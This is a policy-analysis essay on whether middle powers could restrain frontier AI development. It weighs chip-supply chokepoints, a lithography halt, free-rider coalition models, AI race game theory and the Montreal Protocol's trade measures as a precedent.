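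If every one of those states joined and switched off all its AI chips, 82 per cent of the world's AI compute would remain. Going by the chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so it would return to the old total in $\ln(1/0.82)/\ln 2.5 \approx 0.22$ years, or less than three months. Frontier training would lose even less, because the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg's calculation from a database of notable models.

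The members could best influence outsiders through chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that only a few companies can perform, so those companies can hold up everyone else. An AI chip passes through several chokepoints before it reaches a data centre, most of them outside the United States and China.

### From a Dutch machine to Korean memory

Lithography machines print circuits on silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, who formerly led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute. Two German companies are just as hard to replace. Trumpf supplies the laser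 that turns droplets of tin into a source of EUV light, and Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct it. Canon of Japan has worked for years on pressing circuits onto the wafer with a stamp instead, but nobody has made stamps that last.

A rival with the blueprints for an EUV machine would still struggle to build one. According to War on the Rocks, much of the necessary knowledge comes from decades of testing and production failures at ASML and its suppliers. Even ASML shipped only 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, and may reach a little over 100 a year by 2030. If deliveries stopped, chipmakers could not equip new factories, but existing factories would keep producing chips.

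Each wafer also needs specialised chemicals. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating the machine prints on, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that applies it for EUV production. Photoresist keeps for months rather than years, so factories cannot stockpile it for long, and a cut-off would stop production much sooner than a lack of new lithography machines would. But a chemical supplier is easier to replace than ASML. Liu recounts that South Korea built up its own industry after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* recommends chemicals, protective films and similar products as the most realistic way for middle powers to enter the chip industry; American companies could take the same route.

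High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, is the most expensive part of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, made roughly four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. All three have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and the shortage will probably last through 2027, so Micron could not replace lost Korean supply. Four American chip designers took more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a cut-off would probably affect them within months.

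Advance warning would weaken any cut-off. In December 2024, shortly before new American controls closed the Chinese market, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million units of HBM to Chinese customers in a single month. Because the middle-power plan announces its penalties in advance and takes effect only after enough states sign, outsiders would have plenty of time to stockpile anything that can be stored.

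### Taiwan

The processor and the memory are joined in Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and Samsung and Intel can make some advanced chips. But CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that additional capacity takes years to build. If Taiwan stopped exporting, deliveries of new AI chips would fall sharply within weeks.

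Taiwan could do more, and do it faster, than any other member, but it would also find it hardest to join. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, only about a dozen states recognise it, and it has no seat at the United Nations, so it could not simply sign a treaty open to states. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement could admit it on the same basis. Taiwan could also pass matching export rules without joining. Either course would probably anger Beijing, and some governments might stay away for that reason.

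The larger obstacle is security. Chinese forces have rehearsed blockades of Taiwan's ports, most notably in "Justice Mission 2025", an exercise Voronoi describes. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and would need American help in a war, so it's hard to imagine its government denying chips to American companies. A realistic plan has to assume that Taiwan won't join. The other members could still reduce Taiwan's chip output by withholding Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, but this would badly damage the main industry of a small democracy that has no frontier developer of its own.

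### Data centres, energy, minerals and researchers

Members could also close data centres on their soil. The owners are often American, and Epoch AI finds that five American companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Closures would take effect at once, but members could withhold at most the 18 per cent of the world's compute that they host. Chinese developers might suffer more than American ones, which could move their work to the United States. According to Epoch AI, American export rules as of April 2026 generally let Chinese customers rent computing power outside China. The United States has since closed part of that route, the Dutch technology site IO+ reported in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

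Judith Dada, writing in The Economist, listed Canadian and Norwegian energy among the assets that middle powers could pool, as guywj notes in *The Future’s Not Set*. But energy is more useful for attracting data centres than for controlling them, because a developer that cannot use Norwegian hydropower can build a gas plant in Texas.

The members and China could each withhold minerals that the other needs. Liu notes that Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of the silicon for China, so members could hurt Chinese chipmakers by withholding it. But China refines most of the world's rare earths, which the members' factories need.

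Researchers are the hardest asset to withhold, because a free country cannot stop them from moving abroad. Many already work in the two leading countries, which have a significant advantage in top AI researchers, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing The Economist.

### A halt to lithography, with numbers

The strongest step members could take without Taiwan is probably to stop selling and servicing lithography machines. They could do this to China first. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, but more than 300 of its DUV machines are probably in use, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese engineers expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows. The process is slow and ruins many chips, but Huawei relies on it for its AI processors.

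A ban on new sales would have little effect at first. China's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reported in November 2026. A servicing ban would have an effect sooner, because without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. The machines need constant attention, and ASML fulfils more than 99 per cent of parts requests within 24 hours, according to its *Customer support*.

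A milder ban already prevents American toolmakers from servicing their advanced equipment in China, so engineers at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, do some of the maintenance without formal qualifications. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* reports that problems with maintenance and new equipment reduced SMIC's output of sellable chips for more than a month in early 2025. But SMIC kept producing, which suggests that a servicing ban would reduce a factory's output without closing it.

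Slowing American developers would take a much broader halt, covering the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that make their chips. If the world's AI compute is 1 on the day of the halt and has been growing 2.5-fold a year, new chips are then adding $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ a year. If output stays at this rate for 15 months, the middle of the range for Chinese DUV machines, and then either halves or stops, the total would be as follows, ignoring chips that wear out.

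| Time since the halt | No halt | Output halves after 15 months | Output stops after 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 15.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Almost nothing would have changed after six months, but after three years the world would have between a seventh and a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had. EUV machines are more delicate than DUV machines and might fail sooner, but ASML's American staff might keep some of them running against Dutch orders.

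This would affect frontier developers less than the table suggests. Existing chips would keep working. Epoch AI found that developers were still publishing frontier models trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release, and they would use old chips for longer if nothing better replaced them. The top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI notes, so they could grow for a while by outbidding other users. Their suppliers, the big American chip designers, take only about 12 per cent of advanced processor wafers and could likewise buy some that now go into phones. Hospitals and smaller companies, including those in member states, would probably run short of compute first.

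Better methods would also let the remaining chips do more. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a stock 2.1 times today's after three years could do what would take about $2.1 \times 3^3 \approx 57$ times today's stock with today's methods. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A compute shortage would probably slow this progress, because researchers need compute to discover better methods, but AI would keep improving through a complete halt to lithography.

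### American law and the exporters' losses

The Dutch government only partly controls what ASML sells. Under the *de minimis* rule, American export law can cover foreign products that contain more than a set share of American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to some goods that foreigners make with American technology or software. ASML is heavily exposed to these rules because its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and the company makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

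Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the talks of 2022 to 2024 on DUV exports to China. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 to restrict their most advanced DUV machines and introduced the controls that June, but let ASML ship until January 2024. In October 2023, Washington cut the permitted share of American content to zero for some older models bound for advanced Chinese factories, which brought those sales under American law. The Dutch adopted matching controls the next year. The Americans had held off on using the foreign direct product rule mainly to protect their alliances, and none of the former American officials named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

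The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls, including those on servicing, with American ones or face American enforcement. The bill had passed neither chamber by mid-October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*, and the Dutch government has rejected it. If it became law, the coalition would have little lithography left to withhold from China, because Washington would already have cut it off.

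American law can forbid a sale to China, but it cannot easily make ASML deliver a machine to Arizona. If members cut off the United States, the outcome would depend on which side could bear the damage longer. Washington could, for example, stop exports of Cymer's light sources, and ASML could then make no EUV machines for anyone. Dylan argues that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what it supplies, would lose more than the supplier from a cut-off, and could not quickly force the supplier to give in. The Netherlands had a product that nobody could replace, but it could not have outlasted the United States alone. The Dutch case is weaker evidence about a coalition, because Germany, Japan and South Korea could share the pressure and stop supplies of their own. But guywj points out that middle powers have never pooled their leverage this way.

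Exporters would also lose a lot of money. ASML expects revenue of 44 to 45 billion euros in 2026, about a fifth of it from China, so cutting off China completely would cost the company roughly 9 billion euros a year. ASML sells almost nothing in Europe, and most of the other 35 billion comes from the Taiwanese, Korean and American chipmakers that a broader halt would also cover. The company would struggle to survive three years of that broader halt without public money.

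A cut-off would also encourage China to replace what it had lost. China planned to make five DUV immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Information, as cited by the Russian technology site CNews in *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). At 20 a year, China would need 15 years to replace 300 machines. However, the bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. EUV will take longer. As of December 2025, a prototype in Shenzhen had produced EUV light but no working chips, and Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic than the official target of 2028, according to Pao (2025), in *Made-in-China EUV machine targets AI chip output by 2028*.

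Smugglers can get around cut-offs of finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute, with a wide uncertainty range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips are much easier to smuggle than an EUV machine, which can weigh 165 tons.

### Assets that complement AI

Because outsiders can eventually replace a chokepoint, several writers advise middle powers to build complementary assets, which become more valuable as AI improves. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht says that an AI system might design a cure, but somebody still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. Forethought applies the same reasoning to factories, skilled workers and relationships with suppliers. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the profit should go to whoever owns the scarce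 things that AI needs, and most of those are outside the United States.

Chatham House advises countries to concentrate on one or two specialties and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that the best opportunity is in AI for machinery and critical services such as hospitals and power grids, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as what it costs. That opportunity may be limited, because China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and very capable AI could help the United States build the factories it now lacks.

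These assets would help middle powers bargain over access to AI, but they could make an agreement to limit AI harder to reach. A country that made its money manufacturing what frontier models design would lose income if development of those models stopped. Brookings also warns against using supply positions to exert pressure, as the middle-power plan would. Forethought is more open to threats, but to secure access to AI rather than to limit it. If Washington denied middle powers access to frontier AI, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Carrying out that threat would speed up Chinese AI development.

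## Why states stay out and how large a stable group can be

A limit on AI makes the world safer for every state, including those that never signed, but only the members bear the burden. A government that expects others to join therefore has a reason to stay out. Economists call this free riding, and they have studied it mostly in environmental treaties, where a cut in emissions helps every country no matter who makes it.

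### The smallest group that acts

No authority can force a state to join a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) used two models of such agreements and found in both that they achieve very little when many countries share the problem. A simpler model, like those in his later work, shows why.

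Suppose $N$ identical states each decide whether to restrain their AI development. Restraint costs a state $c$, for instance in lost income. It also makes the world safer, which is worth $b$ to every state, including the one that restrains itself. If $b$ is less than $c$, no state restrains itself alone. If $Nb$ is more than $c$, every state would be better off if they all restrained themselves.

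States first choose whether to join. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, and each outsider does whatever suits it best. If $k$ members restrain themselves, each of them gets $kb - c$, so the members choose restraint only if $kb > c$. Each outsider gets $kb$ without restraining itself.

In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised two tests of whether a price-fixing cartel will hold together, and *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes how economists apply them to treaties. A group is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. If a group is large enough to keep acting without one of its members, that member can leave, avoid $c$ and lose only $b$. Members therefore keep leaving until one more departure would make the rest stop acting. An outsider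 that joined a group already acting would bear $c$ and gain only $b$, so it stays out. The only stable group that acts is the smallest one for which $kb > c$.

Take 20 states, with $b = 1$ and $c = 3.5$. Three members would each lose 0.5 by restraining themselves, so they do nothing.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
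| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16.5 | (none left) | 19 |

The stable group has four members. If one of them left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and the one that left would lose its 0.5. A fifth state does not join because it gets 4 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member, a benefit of 5 minus the 3.5 it would lose by restraining itself. The 20 states together gain 66, a fifth of the 330 they would gain if all of them restrained themselves. Adding more states to the world would not make the group larger, because its size depends only on $c$ and $b$.

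Even the group of four may not form. Every government would rather be one of the sixteen that get 4 than one of the four that get 0.5, so each may stay out and hope that others join.

A larger group is stable only when restraint requires a large sacrifice compared with what it achieves, and then states gain little by cooperating. With $c = 18.5$, the stable group has 19 members, but even full cooperation would leave each state only 1.5 better off. The 20 countries that first signed the Call for Control in September 2026 gave up almost nothing by signing, so their number is weak evidence of how many would accept a binding limit.

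### When states are unequal

AI development is far more concentrated than in this example. Suppose restraint by the whole world is still worth 20 to each state, but each state contributes in proportion to its share of AI compute. On Epoch AI's figures, American restraint would be worth 14.4 and Chinese restraint 2. If 18 middle powers split the rest equally, restraint by each would be worth 0.2.

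If the loss from restraint shrank in the same proportion, a middle power would lose 0.7. Four of them would again form a stable group, but each member would gain only 0.1. If each middle power instead lost the full 3.5 by joining, perhaps because a superpower retaliates against members, all 18 would have to join for any of them to gain ($18 \times 0.2 - 3.5 = 0.1$), and the agreement would collapse if one left.

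States also differ in how much they expect to gain from a race. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) argues that a state unsure whether it would win prefers rules that protect the losers, and that its interest in such rules fades as it grows more confident of winning. By this reasoning, middle powers should want limits more than the United States does.

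The same paper finds no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits, notably on nuclear weapons, but they could rely on a major power to protect them. Germany and Japan already have American protection, and an AI agreement that the United States opposed might put that protection at risk.

### Paying others to join

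Members could try to pay other states to join. In the example with 20 identical states, a fifth member loses 2.5 by joining, but the four existing members gain 1 each. They could cover its loss and have 1.5 left over.

Each of the original four would then do better by leaving. To keep all five, the group would have to give each at least the 4 it could get by leaving, or 20 in total. The five have only $5 \times 1.5 = 7.5$ between them, so no division would keep them all in. The 15 remaining outsiders could cover the missing 12.5, since each gains 1 from having a fifth member, but each would rather let the other 14 pay.

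Payments work better when states value restraint differently. A state that valued each act of restraint at 4 would restrain itself even if nobody else did. It could also pay each of the other states the 2.5 net loss from restraining itself, and still gain.

An agreement can also attract members with benefits other than cash payments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to offer signatories a joint research laboratory or a share of AI's benefits. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager note that formal guarantees to share the benefits can persuade weaker states to drop out of a race. But a middle-power agreement would not include the United States and China, the states best placed to offer a share of frontier AI, so its members would need to offer other benefits or penalize states that stay out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, suggests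 trade restrictions as a penalty but warns that strong ones may not be credible.

### A disaster that one developer can cause

In Barrett's basic model, each act of restraint is worth the same no matter how many states have already acted. That assumption suits a harm that builds up gradually, such as a growing number of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but not a disaster that a single developer could cause.

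Suppose that each of the 20 states, if it develops frontier AI, has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, with a loss of 100 to every state. A state that stops removes its own risk, but this helps only if no other developer causes the disaster. If $d$ others are still developing, stopping is worth $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^d$ to each state. With all 19 others developing, this is about 1.4, well below the 3.5 cost of stopping. The value rises to about 3.9 with nine others developing and to 10 with none.

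So no state stops alone, but once ten have stopped, each of the others gains by stopping too. If all 20 stop, none gains by starting again. The full agreement that was impossible in the basic model is now self-enforcing, provided that the first ten states stop.

This does not help middle powers much. If only the United States and China can build AI dangerous enough to cause the disaster, the risk is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19$ per cent whether or not the other 18 states restrain themselves.

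### Danger points, known and unknown

Barrett also found that a known danger point can discourage free riding. Suppose total emissions above a certain level would cause a catastrophe, and countries are together doing just enough to stay below it. A country that stopped doing its share would bring the catastrophe on itself as well as on everyone else. Each country then has reason to do its part as long as it trusts the others to do theirs, which makes this a coordination problem. But free riding returns if nobody knows where the danger point is.

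Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost a further sum. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and made nonbinding pledges of how many chips they would buy.

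In the simplest version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players bought their shares, a player who bought nothing would save €6 but lose €15.75, including €0.75 in small payments that the missing chips would have brought.

In another version, a computerised spinning wheel picked the required number after everyone had bought their chips, with any number between 100 and 200 equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the regular payment. A €1 chip was therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer.

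| What players knew | Average pledge per player | Average bought per player | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold known, loss between €10 and €20 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss known | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets and promised slightly more, but bought about half as many chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold each had one player who bought far fewer chips than promised, so a single member can cause coordination to fail.

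In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail when it was above it, and their experiments strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, a player recovers the cost of a €1 chip only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips ($15/16 + 0.05 \approx 1$), whereas the actual range was 100.

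This is a problem for red lines in AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous, or how much compute training one would take. Better training methods also keep reducing that amount. A treaty could still set an exact cap, which would make cheating easier to recognise. But a government that went slightly over the cap would probably raise the risk of disaster only slightly, so it would face much the same temptation as a student deciding whether to buy one more chip.

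The results also suggest that research into where the danger begins would increase cooperation more than research into how bad a disaster would be, at least among governments that already expect a very bad one. Even an uncertain threshold may help, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites one study in which an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than no threshold.

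A game played by students for a few euros is weak evidence about governments, and AI also differs from the game. The players' chips were added together, so every player could help to reach the threshold. The danger from AI probably depends more on the most capable system anywhere, which a country far behind the frontier does not affect. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes the related point that when the largest emitters' help is needed to avoid crossing a climate threshold, each of them has reason to act if it is confident that enough others will. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how the United States and China might behave than to what middle powers can achieve by themselves.

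### Whether racing is rational

Models of AI races usually have a few rivals and a prize for coming first. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider states developing a dangerous military technology. Each can make it safer or try to get it sooner, and an accident would harm them all. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide the winner. Learning how capable a rival is can raise or lower the risk. States that find they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that find they are close may sacrifice safety for speed. Inspections that revealed capabilities could therefore make a race more dangerous if the agreement then broke down.

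*Safety Not Guaranteed* is more reassuring about countries that are behind. In its model, such a country does not deploy a risky technology before it catches up if its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. Most middle powers may meet at least one of these conditions.

Many people who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) see the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI is AI that can match the most competent humans at all cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma argument before arguing against it. If neither of two rivals races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each rival therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Only the order of these numbers matters. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon,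 that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that the winner's identity matters greatly for national security, and that the other side is racing or probably will.

The payoffs change if racing is dangerous. Suppose each racer adds a risk that lowers both sides' payoffs by $r$. If its rival pauses, a state gets 3 by pausing and $4 - r$ by racing. If its rival races, it gets $-r$ by pausing and $2 - 2r$ by racing. When $r$ is less than 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. When $r$ is more than 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does. When $r$ is between 1 and 2, each state does best by matching its rival's choice.

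The case in between is a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is one. Because a race would be so dangerous, they reason, a state that cares most about its survival should prefer cooperation, provided it can trust its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner disagrees. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, he calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

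*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows a more detailed calculation. It assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while pausing to maximise safety carries none. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the formulas give the following results:

- If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good, both states race.
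- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does.
- Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does.

In the model, a state that is ahead may choose to pause while its rival keeps racing to overtake it. Adding more players would probably make a pause less likely. Pausing in the model also looks easier than accepting a ban would be, because a state that pauses can still win. A middle power with no realistic chance of winning hardly faces the choice between racing and pausing.

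Even when both sides prefer an agreement, one may worry that the other will break it first. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement is more stable when defecting first adds less to a state's chance of winning the race, and when the agreement does more to reduce the chance of catastrophe. How much states expect it to reduce that chance again depends on how dangerous they think the race is.

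### What depends on believing that AI risk is large

Barrett's basic model predicts a small group even if states do not believe that AI could be catastrophic, and greater concern makes the stable group smaller at first. If the benefit $b$ to each state from one act of restraint rises from 1 to 2 while the cost $c$ stays at 3.5, two states are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the other 18 can free ride. Free riding ends only when $b$ exceeds $c$, and then every state restrains itself without a treaty.

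The more hopeful results depend on how much states expect to lose in a disaster. In the example where any developer can cause one, all 20 states stop because each expects to lose 100. If they expected to lose 30, a state would gain only 3 by stopping, even after all the others had stopped, and would give up 3.5, so nobody would stop. If just one government held this lower estimate, the other 19 would still gain by stopping, but its programme would leave everyone with a 10 per cent risk of disaster.

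Governments could easily disagree by this much, since experts do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases its 15 per cent risk partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was asked, between 38 and 51 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest thought it less likely.

Believing that AI will be very powerful can also strengthen the case for racing, because it makes winning seem more valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, a country that lost the race could still defend itself, which would make racing less urgent without making AI safer.

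Governments that agree on the danger may need little more than shared rules and some assurance that others will follow them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager recommend explicit rewards and penalties when states face a prisoner's dilemma. A middle-power agreement would probably need these too, because it would have to attract governments less worried about AI than its founders.

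## How membership can be made to pay

A group of states that agree to restrain themselves tends to stay small because outsiders can benefit without restraining themselves. Its founders can try to change this by penalising outsiders, keeping some benefits for members, or promising that nobody has to act until enough others have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, did all three, and every member state of the United Nations now belongs to it.

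### Nordhaus's tariff

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide emitted. The group would put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff based on each product's emissions, which would be hard to calculate and would hurt most exporters too little to change their governments' minds.

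He divided the world into 15 regions and let each weigh the cost of cutting its emissions against the climate benefits and the effect on its trade. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no stable club cut emissions much more than its members would have separately. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all regions. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

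High carbon prices are a problem for a climate club because the cost of joining rises faster than the price. If emission cuts grow in proportion to the carbon price, quadrupling the price means four times the cuts at four times the average cost, or sixteen times the total cost. But the tariff hurts an outsider just as much whether the club's carbon price is $25 or $100. If AI is similar, modest penalties might persuade governments to require testing before release, but persuading them to halt frontier training would take very heavy penalties.

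Tariffs also punish outsiders at an unusually low cost to the country that imposes them. A small tariff can even make that country better off, because it raises revenue and some foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. Under the export bans in the middle-power plan, by contrast, a Dutch government that stopped ASML's sales would lose revenue, so outsiders have more reason to doubt that it would keep the ban in place. Tariffs on AI services would be closer to Nordhaus's idea, but a chatbot's answers don't pass through customs, so members would have to collect the money from the supplier's local subsidiary or its customers.

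### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and wanted governments to change trade law to make retaliation illegal. Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford (2016) dropped this assumption in *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs*. In their model, regions outside a coalition can respond to carbon tariffs by cutting emissions, retaliating or doing nothing. The threat of tariffs still persuaded some regions to cut emissions, which made reducing global emissions much cheaper than if the coalition had acted alone.

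In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) used more detailed data on trade between countries and industries. They found that taxing the carbon in imports cuts emissions very little, while a club that uses trade taxes to punish non-members can cut them a great deal. The result depended heavily on who founded the club, because non-members lose more when they are excluded from a bigger market. This is a problem for a middle-power agreement, because the United States and China, which together produce about 42 per cent of the world's output, would both start outside it.

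Retaliation by outsiders can reduce the gain from joining. In the earlier example of 20 identical states, joining a group already restraining itself left a state 2.5 worse off. Suppose each member now imposes a loss of 0.25 on each outsider without losing anything itself. An outsider facing $k$ members then gains $0.25k - 2.5$ by joining. If each outsider retaliates by imposing a loss of 0.25 on each member, a state that joins is hit by the $19 - k$ states still outside, and its gain falls to $0.25k - 2.5 - 0.25(19-k)$.

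| Members already in | Gain from joining, no retaliation | Gain from joining, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.5 | −5.25 |
| 10 | 0 | −2.25 |
| 11 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| 14 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Every outsider wants to join once 11 states are in, or 15 if there is retaliation. Once all 20 have joined, nobody gains by leaving, because a state that left would save 2.5 and lose 4.75 in penalties. Reaching that point is difficult because four founders acting alone would each lose 4 to retaliation, far more than the 0.5 they gained in the original example. Real states are also unequal, and losing American trade would hurt most middle powers far more than losing trade with a typical member.

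### How the ozone treaty did it

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and several related chemicals. Its parties stopped importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits. As more countries joined, non-parties had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell products made with them.

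The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided that this was impractical. An AI agreement would face a harder version of the same problem. Members could refuse to buy a forbidden model's services, but if an outsider used the model to design a better engine, a customs inspector could not tell that from the engine.

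The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries paid the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India had both refused to join without such help. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and neither group can outvote the other.

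Researchers disagree about how much each of these measures mattered. Barrett gives the trade bans much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that they made staying out worse than joining once enough countries had joined, and that the parties rarely had to use them because the threat was credible. DeSombre and Kauffman (1996) called the fund a "partial success story". The effects of the bans and the fund are hard to separate because the bans threatened the same countries that the fund paid.

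Others think the treaty's task was easy. *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the treaty required it, which suggests that they were acting in their own interest. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) emphasises the expert panels, which repeatedly found that industry could replace the chemicals faster than governments had expected.

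American estimates from the time support the doubters. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly from avoided cancer deaths. It estimated benefits of nearly $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. So the largest consumer of the chemicals wanted the treaty and needed no penalty to join. The trade bans probably helped bring in countries for which CFCs were a minor industry, but nobody has shown that the bans could have forced the United States to give up something it wanted to keep.

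### Benefits that members could keep to themselves

Founders can also attract members by offering club benefits, which members share and outsiders do not get. Members must possess such a benefit and be able and willing to withhold it from outsiders. The governments most interested in AI safety have so far called for broad access instead. The call published by the President of the Republic of Finland is for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". November's Paris declaration, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), refers to AI that is "widely available to all".

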